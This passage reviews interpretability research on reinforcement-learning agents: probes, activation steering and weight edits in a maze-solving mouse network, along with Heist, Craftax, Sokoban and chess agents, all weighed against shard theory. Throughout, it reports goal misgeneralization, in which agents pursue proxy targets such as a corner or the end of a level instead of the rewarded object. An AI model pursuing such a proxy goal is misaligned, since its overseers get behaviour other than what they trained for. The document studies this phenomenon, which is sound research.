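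One reader of the questionnaire asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if a given assumption held and if it failed. Without this, they warned, a forecaster who turns out wrong can easily explain the error away and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. The weight on the decision square's distance from the corner illustrates this risk, because its sign was the opposite of what the team expected. The team attributed this to a probable artefact of the regression and kept the idea behind its forecast. That may have been right, but the team had not written down beforehand what a wrong sign would mean.

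In a separate discussion in 2023, a critic complained that Turner's use of words like "motivations" was too vague for anyone to tell whether he was right. Turner replied that his reasoning was informal but his forecasts could still be graded. Grading shows whether the forecaster was right, but a correct forecast supports shard theory only if it follows from the theory, which is hard to establish while the theory is informal. Turner has conceded that shard theory does not yet make precise predictions.

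Shard theory suggests that the cheese's distance from the corner matters less as the training region grows. Someone who expects only a vague mixture of habits has no particular reason to predict this trend, so a forecast about the networks trained with other cheese regions could have been more distinctive. However, the questionnaire covers only the network with n = 5. The published weights show no such trend.

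## Later experiments on the maze networks

Turner's 2023 questionnaire asked whether a simple formula could recover the cheese's position from the network's activations. His team published no answer, but in September 2024 a student on a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, came close to giving one. The student suspected that cheese influences the mouse only from nearby, and wanted to know whether this is because information about distant cheese gets lost in the network or because it arrives but has little effect on the moves.

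### Probing each layer for the cheese

A probe is a small formula that predicts a fact about the input from a network's activations. The experimenter shows the network many pictures, records one layer's activations for each, and fits the formula to them. If it then predicts well, the layer contains the fact in a form that is easy to extract. The student's probe was a logistic regression, which Turner's group had also used for the mouse's choices. It predicted whether the maze contained cheese from the k activations in the layer that correlate most strongly with its presence. If a probe succeeds with a small k, the information is concentrated in a few activations. The pictures all showed a 15-by-15 maze without inner walls. Half contained cheese, and the mouse and the cheese could be on any square.

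The probes were perfectly accurate in most layers and still about 90% accurate at the final output, the numbers that become the move probabilities. The student had expected them to succeed in the early layers and fail in some later one when the mouse was far from the cheese. The main change between layers was in how many activations the probes needed: more than 100 after the first residual block, more than 50 after the second, and one after the third, the layer where Turner's group found the cheese-tracking channels.

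The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because in an empty maze almost any disturbance not caused by the mouse indicates cheese. Unless the background varies, there are only 225 different pictures without cheese, one for each square the mouse can stand on, compared with 50,400 with cheese. A balanced set of examples therefore either repeats the cheese-free pictures many times or is very small, and a probe with hundreds of weights could memorize them. The single activation would not be enough in a large maze, because each activation in that layer depends on a patch roughly 40 pixels wide, which just covers a 15-by-15 maze but not a 25-by-25 one.

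Guessing would give 50%, so the 90% accuracy at the output means that cheese usually affects the move probabilities, even where the arrows look unchanged. Its influence seems to fade gradually with distance.

The student also measured how much the cheese changes each layer:

difference = ‖a(cheese) − a(no cheese)‖ / √n

The numerator is the length of the difference between the two sets of activations, and n is the number of activations in the layer. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved along the diagonal towards the top right. In the first two IMPALA blocks, the difference hardly depended on the mouse's position. From the third block on, it did. The effect was strongest in the fully connected layer, where the difference shrank markedly once the mouse was about four squares diagonally, or eight steps, from the cheese.

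The result for the early layers mostly follows from the network's design, since the cheese and the mouse change separate patches of early activations unless they are close together. The result for the late layers supports the contextual reading, because information about distant cheese reaches those layers but has little effect there. Context therefore seems to matter after the network has detected the cheese.

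But the student tested only one cheese position this way. It is as far as possible from the training region, and the 2023 regressions suggest that cheese attracts the mouse least there. The pull may reach farther than four squares when the cheese is elsewhere. If it never did, it would be hard to explain why the 2023 mouse chose the cheese in 71% of mazes, although many of those mazes were small.

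A second set of probes predicted the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese. With 10,000 activations from the layer that Turner's group had edited, the probe accounted for 98% of the variation in distance. The output of the first residual block in the third IMPALA block worked best overall, and even one activation from it noticeably improved the prediction. In mazes without walls, however, the probe may have picked up the number of steps to the cheese instead.

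All these probes show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* (June 2024), ran into a related problem when they searched policy networks for an internal estimate of how well a game is going. Their agents played Pong, so the results do not change the maze findings. A probe trained without labelled examples mostly picked up which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. In the policy network, only probes fitted to the critic's outputs found the estimate.

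Results from a similar search in the maze network would be harder to interpret. Dumas and his co-authors mostly studied an agent whose policy and critic have separate convolutional layers, whereas the mouse's policy and critic share theirs. An estimate of value in the shared layers could serve only the critic and have no influence on the mouse's moves.

### From a place to a direction

The cheese-tracking channels mark a location, but the network has to output a direction. In July 2023 a trainee on ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, looked for the step that converts one into the other and described the results in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*. The trainee built two mazes that differ by a single wall, with the path to the cheese going up in one and right in the other. Activations that are equal in both mazes cannot encode this difference,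 so the trainee looked for those that differed most.

The strongest candidate was channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. The trainee added up its activations in each of the two mazes and in rotated copies of them. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two cases where the way to the cheese was up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for "right".

The next test used only 25-by-25 mazes in which the mouse was on the decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. The table shows the percentage of mazes with each outcome. "That way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

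| Channel and cheese position | Cheese is that way, mouse goes | Corner is that way, mouse goes | Cheese is that way, mouse doesn't go | Corner is that way, mouse doesn't go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121, cheese in training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121, cheese elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73, cheese in training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73, cheese elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

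When the cheese is in the training region, a strong signal in channel 121 means that moving up leads to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same signal usually means that moving up leads to the corner, and the mouse still goes up in 95% of mazes. In all these mazes, moving up led to the cheese or the corner, never just to a dead end or back to the start, so the network must have computed much of the route by this layer.

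Other channels also affect the mouse's choice. In mazes with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse ignored a strong "up" signal in 11% of cases where up led to the cheese, but in under 1% of cases where up led to the corner. The table doesn't show what the mouse does when the signal is weak. The trainee also warned that the decision square tends to be closer to both destinations when the cheese is in the training region, which may exaggerate the contrast.

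To test whether the channel causes the moves, the trainee set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese at the bottom right, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. The unmodified mouse found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the edited mouse in 52%. Only the edited mouse found it in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%. If the edit did nothing, chance would make these two outcomes about equally common, so the edit had a real effect. The four published percentages add up to only 98, but the gap is too small to change the result.

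The edit makes the mouse go up less, but it may not make the mouse pursue cheese more. A mouse that seldom goes up will reach the bottom right more often whether or not there is cheese there. The trainee did not report any runs without cheese. Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important changed the arrows a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese in the original maze. The information about direction is therefore spread over many channels, like the information about the cheese's location in the earlier layer.

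The trainee concluded that the network contains many components that each push toward a particular move, and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter called this "basically a shard theory picture". The trainee, who had not thought of shard theory while writing, agreed that it fits well. This is weak evidence for shard theory, since someone who wasn't looking for shards described something like them.

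Channel 121 is not itself a shard, because a shard pushes towards a particular outcome and this channel pushes up whether the cheese or the corner lies that way. If the network has a cheese shard and a corner shard, their effects have already merged into shared direction signals by the last convolutional layer. On the contextual reading, the competition between cheese and corner must therefore be at least partly settled between the layer with the cheese-tracking channels and the last convolutional layer. That agrees with the BlueDot student's finding that the mouse's distance from the cheese begins to matter in the third block. The trainee also found that channel 121 points to the cheese less often the farther the cheese is from the corner, which matches the strongest effect in the 2023 regressions.

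### How definite the pull towards the corner is

The BlueDot student removed the cheese as well as the walls, to see whether the mouse would head for the top-right corner from everywhere. This tendency was clear only near the edges and corners of the maze. In the middle, the arrows showed no distinct preference.

The missing preference counts against a single, well-defined corner goal, but it may only mean that the network handles open floor badly, since an empty maze is very unlike the training mazes. The ARENA trainee had noticed that the maze generator always puts walls on the squares whose row and column numbers are both odd, counting from zero. An empty 15-by-15 maze therefore has 49 squares, out of 225, where the mouse could never have stood during training.

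Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the walls and looked at the move probabilities in individual mazes, using one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In a maze without cheese, the mouse's probability of going up was over 80%. To test whether this was just a habit of moving up, they built a maze in which the path to the corner led left but the mouse could also go up. It went left with a probability of 96%. At least in that maze, the mouse was heading for a place and not just moving up out of habit.

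They also tested whether the top-right corner was a stopover on the way to the cheese. With cheese at the bottom left, the mouse moved right, away from it, with a probability of 69%. They then put the mouse in the top-right corner, where it should have turned towards the cheese if the corner had been a stopover. It went down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. These results count against both the stopover idea and the idea that the mouse tries to stay in the corner. The move down is consistent with the 2023 runs that ended on the right-hand side, well below the corner.

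Each of these tests used a single maze, so they illustrate possible behaviour but give little evidence of how common it is. Trim and Grayston also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a chosen output. With the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area at the top right, but highlighted the cheese only slightly. This fits the finding that distant cheese has a weak effect.

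Their study of the early layers is also consistent with the probe results. They saw no early channel that singled out the cheese, but grouping the positions in the first layer by their values across all 64 channels separated the cheese from the walls and floor. Information about the cheese is therefore present from the first layer, spread over many channels, and becomes concentrated later. The same method produced no readable groups at the layer with channel 55.

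### Retraining the mouse with some cheese elsewhere

These studies all examine networks that were already trained. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) instead trained new mice to find out how often the cheese must be elsewhere during training before a mouse stops treating the corner as its goal. Their version of the task, Cheese in the Corner, uses 13-by-13 mazes with walls on random squares. The mouse starts on a random square, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They varied the share of training mazes with randomly placed cheese from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the mice on mazes with randomly placed cheese.

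A few mazes with cheese outside the corner may not be enough to keep a network from learning the wrong goal. The reward for the cheese is 1, and discounting can only lower it. If 1% of the mazes have cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward compared with a perfect mouse. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce such a mouse. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors prove a general version of this. Their proof shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely, because it doesn't model what networks learn easily.

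Their remedy is to choose training mazes by regret:

regret = best achievable reward in this maze − the mouse's reward in this maze

A mouse that ignores the cheese has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. A program that looks for mazes with high regret will therefore show the mouse the rare mazes with cheese outside the corner much more often. If the mouse can see the whole maze and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its reward is provably within ε of the best possible on any mixture of mazes. Choosing mazes with low reward would work less well, because the program could pick mazes in which the cheese is unreachable.

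The program keeps a stock of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trains the mouse on them. One version, ACCEL, also adds altered copies, with walls or the mouse's starting square changed. For the best achievable reward, the program uses either the highest reward so far in that maze or the exact value, computed from the shortest path.

| Share of mazes with randomly placed cheese | Ordinary training | Training on high-regret mazes |
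|---|---|---|
| 0% | Corner | Corner, unless the program may also move the cheese |
| 0.001% | Corner | Cheese, with ACCEL and exact regret |
| 1% | Corner | Cheese, with every version |
| 10% | Roughly where the mouse starts to go for the cheese | Cheese |

The 10% threshold varies between tasks. In a similar task with a dish in place of the corner, 1% was enough for ordinary training, and Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The threshold also can't be applied directly to the 2023 networks, which differed in the size of the training region, not in how often the cheese could be anywhere.

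The most relevant result for shard theory is a set of maps showing how well a mouse does in one maze layout with the cheese on each of 122 squares. As the share of exceptions rises or the training method improves, the mouse succeeds on more squares. Some intermediate mice get the cheese in some places and miss it in others, like the mouse that Turner's group studied. Someone who expects agents to have several contextual goals would expect such mice.

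The maps don't show what separates the good squares from the bad ones, though, and shard theory makes no obvious prediction, since the exceptional cheese could be anywhere. The maps also come from one of the eight networks trained under each set of conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues described each failing mouse as pursuing a single wrong goal and did not look inside the networks. Their work provides little evidence for or against the contextual reading, but it shows that the training mazes strongly affect which behaviour emerges.

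The ARENA trainee offered what they called a wild guess that a mixture could arise if the mouse first learns to go to the corner, then begins to learn about cheese, and training ends before the old goal has gone. Once the mouse reaches the cheese almost every time, training has little left to correct, so the old goal could persist for a long time. The only related evidence is from the dish task, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made the mice only slightly more robust.

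For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another maze task from Langosco and colleagues. The agent learns to fetch a yellow diamond and must then choose between a red diamond and a yellow line. After more than 10 million test episodes, they concluded that agents prefer colour to shape because they learn to detect the object through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. If such choices are also arbitrary in the cheese task, a single network is weak evidence of what training usually produces.

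### The replication record

Nobody outside Turner's group appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 regressions, resampling test or retargeting scores, even though the code and data are public. Nobody has reported making the same edits to a newly trained copy of the n = 5 network either. The ARENA trainee and the BlueDot student worked on the same network that Mini and colleagues had studied, so any peculiarity of that network would also affect their results.

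The later work also has some ties to the original team. The trainee used the team's software, a member of the team advised the student, and Trim and Grayston thank Turner, Mini and Grietzer for guidance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are the most independent from Turner's group, but they built a different maze and did not try any of the edits. One of them, David Krueger, also worked on the original study of goal misgeneralization.

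The studies have also had little peer review. The trainee's study, the student's study and the Pong study are forum posts, and the Pong researchers call theirs an initial exploration. Trim and Grayston's paper is a preprint with no sign of review. Ramanauskas and Şimşek presented their work at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, where review is usually lighter than for the main conference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues thank anonymous reviewers in their preprint but name no journal or conference.

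An ordinary Cheese in the Corner training run takes about 40 minutes on a single A100, a powerful data-centre chip, compared with roughly 30 hours for each of the 2023 networks.

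## Tests in other games

If shard theory holds for reinforcement learning in general, agents in other games should also have tendencies that depend on the situation and on what earned reward in training. Researchers have looked inside agents that play a platform game, collect keys, cross small gridworlds, push boxes and play chess. None appears to have set out to test shard theory. Some tried Turner's edits in a new game, and one experimenter decided afterwards that the agent's behaviour resembled shards. Most were studying other questions, such as whether a network can plan, so their results bear on the theory only indirectly.

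### CoinRun

Researchers were making edits like those in the maze before shard theory existed. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent for CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right, past enemies and spinning saws, to a coin at the end of the level. The agent's network had five convolutional layers and no memory, and was trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. In the third layer, the researchers found features that responded to particular kinds of object. They edited weights by hand to make one version of the agent blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

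| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits were narrow but incomplete. When Hilton's group made the saws invisible in the picture, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit had roughly two-fifths of the effect of full blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half before the agent's other abilities suffered. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting saws. The maze network similarly tracks cheese in several channels.

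An edit of this kind has to work anywhere on the screen, because the picture scrolls as the agent runs. The cheese vector hides cheese in only one place. Early in the maze project, Turner estimated a 70% chance that adding and subtracting vectors would work at least as well as the saw edit. He lowered the estimate to 40% in March 2023, when he realized that the saw moves across the picture.

Blinding an agent to saws reveals little about its goals. Langosco and colleagues tested goals by moving the coin, and their agent ran on to the end of the level. The agent may still have had a slight interest in the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it, so they estimated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this estimate implied. *CoinRun* (2023), which followed the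 same training recipe, reports a similar gap. Its agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. This seems more likely than an interest in the coin, since the agent was also observed running past the coin without seeking it out.

The policy and the critic of the CoinRun agent had also learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's value estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that chose its moves using the critic would have stopped there. This counts against a single scale of value shared by the whole network, but the policy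 alone still followed the simple rule of going right.

More variety in training removed the problem. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. In the largest mazes, the region where the cheese was placed in training also covered a fifth of the width and height, yet the mouse still tended to go towards the corner. The shape of the levels may explain the difference. An agent might tend both to go right and to grab nearby coins. In CoinRun, going right brings it close to nearly every coin, so it would look as if it only wanted coins. In a maze, going to the corner often leads away from the cheese, so the two tendencies can be told apart.

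### Steering the Heist agent

The most direct attempt to repeat the cheese vector experiment in a new game produced no result. In 2023 Wei presented *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a project for MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students. Wei trained PPO agents in Minigrid, a set of small grid-based tasks, and planned to subtract a "key vector", made in the same way as the cheese vector, so that the agent would avoid the key. The slides list the replication as future work. The test would have been difficult because the agent sees only part of the grid at a time. The key shifts within its view whenever the agent moves, so a vector that marks one place in the picture would soon stop matching the key's position.

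Heist provides better evidence. In this game the agent walks through a maze, collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open the matching locks, and then reaches a gem. Langosco and colleagues had already used a variant in which keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward. They trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them had always helped the agent earn reward.

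For *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the Cape Town student trained a five-layer convolutional network on the ordinary game, then put it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of trials it went for the blue key first, as it had always had to in training because of the locks.

Vectors computed with Mini and colleagues' method redirected this agent much less effectively than adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent could still navigate the maze. The student traced the effect to negative activations that mark the areas the agent has yet to visit. These activations move toward zero as the agent collects each object, and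 in one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. The student could not fully explain why subtracting one leads the agent to the red key.

A gentler edit supports this account. The student set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, a value the network produces in normal play, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed areas.

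Some of these results fit shard theory. The preference for blue is left over from training and no longer serves a purpose, and the stage of the game determines which object attracts the agent. But the same channels serve all four objects, so the student found no separate part that could count as a blue-key shard or a green-key shard. An experimenter can switch the agent from one target to another but has no obvious way to remove one tendency without affecting the others. Most of the detailed results come from one snapshot of one small network, and the student cautions that they may not extend to larger ones.

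### Tendencies that switch with the context

Joseph Bloom's gridworld agent comes closer to having separate parts for separate tendencies. It is a decision transformer, a network that learns by imitating recorded games. It takes the current observation and a target reward, and predicts the action that followed in recordings with that reward. It should play well when the experimenter sets a high target and badly when the target is low.

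Bloom and Colognese (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, describe such an agent for a Minigrid task in which it must reach a goal square without hitting walls or moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 and a collision earns −1. The network learned a different combination of behaviours for each target:

| Target reward | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
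| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Goes there |

The network has one layer, with two attention heads, which move information between parts of the input, and a small block of ordinary neurons. Bloom replaced the output of each component in turn with its average. With one head averaged, the agent ran into obstacles even when the target was 0.9. With the other averaged, it entered the goal square from above when the target was −1, and with the block of neurons averaged, it entered from the left. Turner commented that he strongly agreed that training produces behaviours that depend on context, but that even he had not expected such strong localization.

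The split between entering from above and entering from the left is a better candidate for subshards than the maze group's three channels, because two parts of the network each prevent the same outcome in different circumstances and Bloom could disable them separately. However, Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The context is also a number that the experimenter supplies, and the network learned by imitation, so the result is only weak evidence about what reward training produces by itself.

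An accident in the same project shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on details other than reward. The game encodes an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, so the network's input value for an obstacle was three-quarters of its value for the goal. Early versions of the agent avoided both obstacles and the goal. Turner took this as an illustration of his view that reward shapes an agent rather than becoming its aim, and thought he had weakly predicted it. The result also illustrates a difficulty for his theory, since someone who knew only the reward schedule would not have expected the agent to avoid the only square that gives a reward.

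Results in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, led a MATS trainee who had not started from shard theory to use the word "shard". In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the trainee trained a transformer for a billion steps. The transformer had about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations. The game rewards many achievements, such as gathering resources and crafting tools, and the trainee looked for activations that represented the agent's current goal. Probes on the activations predicted the goal well, but so did probes that used only the game's observation, and steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

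Changing weights worked better. The trainee fine-tuned copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and then moved the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the copy. The trainee concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, "like a shard activating when certain conditions apply", and that fine-tuning strengthens some of them. They found no general planning ability that could be directed at an arbitrary goal.

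The transplant shows that a small change to the weights can produce a behaviour. It does not show that those weights held a cow-hunting tendency before the extra training, because the trainee chose them by how they differed afterwards. A stricter test would be to find the relevant weights in the original agent, switch them off, and check whether the agent stops hunting cows but still gathers coal.

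### Building separate tendencies in

Experimenters can build separate tendencies into a network instead of searching for them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a way to do this. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the learning signal passing through each connection by a factor chosen for each example, usually 1 or 0. A factor of 0 blocks the learning signal through that connection but leaves the network's output unchanged, because activations still pass forwards. Experimenters can therefore have different kinds of episode adjust different parts of the network. One application is a gridworld agent whose parts hold separate behaviours.

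This shows that one network can contain separate tendencies and still function. It gives little support to the claim that ordinary training produces them, because the experimenter decides which part of the network learns from which situation. In ordinary training, nothing in the basic update rule separates the computations for cheese from those for the corner, and in the Heist network the computations for different objects overlap almost completely.

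Such an agent could still help with the maze question, because its builder would know in advance how many tendencies it has and could use it to test the methods of Turner's group. Nobody knows how often those methods would find two tendencies in a network that has only one, or miss them in a network that has two.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The strongest contrast to the mouse comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network, which carries activations over from each move to the next. The network runs through its three convolutional layers three times per move. It learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game.

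Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly. To look for such sequences, they trained probes on the 32 activations that each layer has for each square. One probe predicted in which direction, if ever, the agent would next push a box off the square. Another predicted from which direction, if ever, the agent would next step onto it. Each probe has 32 weights, w, for each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and picks the answer with the highest score w · g, where g is the square's activations. The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. During the network's computation, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes change when a route turns out to be blocked.

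The probes can also be used to edit the plan. To make the network represent "left" on a square, Bush's group added the probe's weights for "left" to that square's activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and those for a direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

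| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though results varied widely between attempts, so a crude disturbance is sometimes enough in these levels. The trained vectors were much more reliable.

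Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a similar approach on difficult standard levels with a network of 1.29 million weights. Their probe could read off more than 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. They edited the activations h by the smallest change that raises the score for a chosen direction to a set value α:

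h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that direction. The edit changed the box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, it could send the box in at least one of the three alternative directions without the box getting stuck. The edited network seldom pushed a box against a wall if it would later need to move the box away again. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, far less often than in the hand-made levels of Bush's group.

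When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the Sokoban network, it usually found a better one and followed it. The mouse would also return to its usual route once an edit stopped, but only because it has no memory. The Sokoban network replaced a plan it already held in memory, as one would expect of an agent that pursues an outcome and doesn't just react to what is in front of it.

The network also sometimes "paces", walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They conclude that the network paces to gain time for computation. Pacing looks like deliberate planning, but it is also a context-dependent behaviour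 that training reinforced because it increased reward.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later analyzed part of this mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high activation on a square means that a box will be pushed that way if it gets there. The filters between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and obstacles produce negative values that stop the extension. The Sokoban channels hold a whole route at once, whereas the channels that researchers found in the maze network each represent a single place or direction.

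Researchers have not settled whether the network compares complete plans and picks the best. Bush's group describe the network's method as resembling a search that evaluates routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan is and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in that sense. Neither group tested what the network is planning for. Putting boxes on targets earned the reward in both training and the tests, so the experiments could not have revealed a proxy goal.

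### Look-ahead in chess

Chess gives a second example of planning, in a much larger network. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

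The researchers first changed a small detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and copied the activations of one square from the altered position into the original. In the tenth layer, overwriting the destination square of the third move (the player's second, after the opponent's reply) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that passes information from the destination square of the third move back to that of the first. A simple probe predicted the third move correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

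Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to require look-ahead and followed only the best line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but its look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

Even this planner does not always act on its plan. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles a middle layer already had the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's own value estimate was higher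 after the correct move than after the move it chose. The correct moves were usually sacrifices, checks or captures, and the network mostly replaced them with quiet moves. When they steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This resembles a contest between shards, in which a habit of caution that is useful in most positions overrides a plan. But the plan and the caution both serve the same outcome, winning the game, so the result is better evidence that one network can choose moves in several competing ways than that it has several goals. It also weakens the contrast between planners and bundles of tendencies, since a network can plan and still rely partly on rules of thumb.

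### Why some agents look like planners

Shard theory does not deny that agents plan, and a planner with several goals would suit it well. Evidence of planning counts against a narrower claim, that reward training mostly produces reflexes, and it would count against shard theory if the plans also served the same goal in every context. The agents differ in ways that could account for how they look:

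| Agent | Network | Learned from | Fixed during training | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | 15 convolutional layers, no memory | Reward | Cheese near the corner | Cheese or corner, depending on the maze |
| CoinRun | Same design | Reward | Coin at the right-hand end | Runs right |
| Heist | 5 convolutional layers | Reward | Order of the keys | Keeps to that order without locks |
| Gridworld | 1-layer transformer | Recorded games | Position of the goal | Switches with the target reward |
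| Craftax | Transformer with memory | Reward | List of achievements | Reflexes tied to goals |
| Sokoban | Recurrent, convolutional | Reward | Four boxes, size of the level | Plans many steps ahead |
| Chess | 15-layer transformer | Results of an explicit search | Rules of the game | Looks ahead, sometimes overruled |

Network size does not explain which agents plan. The Sokoban network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues has about a third as many weights as the mouse's network, and the Craftax agent has more than either. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the Craftax agent has memory and did not appear to plan, while the chess network looks ahead in a single pass. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a residual network, which is closer to the mouse's design.

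How much reward a mistake loses may better explain why some agents learn to look ahead. A mouse that wastes 20 steps loses only about 2% of its reward. In Sokoban, one wrong push can lose the 10 points for finishing the level, so training has much more to correct in an agent that doesn't look ahead. The chess network had another incentive to look ahead because it learned to reproduce the results of a program that searches through future moves. It is therefore weak evidence about what reward alone produces.

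Training on more levels may also make a network easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and judged how many of each network's features a person could interpret. Averaged over two runs and two judges, the share rose from 20% to 84%. They warn that the judging was subjective and call the link highly unproven. The maze networks also trained on 100,000 levels, which may help explain why Turner's group could find readable channels. But varying the maze layout did not separate the cheese from the corner, because the cheese stayed in the same region. Sokoban agents can't rely on a fixed location, because the boxes and targets appear in different places and the agent has to find them.

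The researchers moved the cheese and the coin to places where a substitute goal would show in the agent's behavior, but they gave the Sokoban and chess networks problems in which the trained goal was still the right one. Someone who had watched the mouse only in its training mazes would have concluded that it pursued only the cheese. Bush's and Taufeeque's groups tried unfamiliar Sokoban levels, with extra boxes or larger grids, but these changes make the puzzle harder without making the goal ambiguous.

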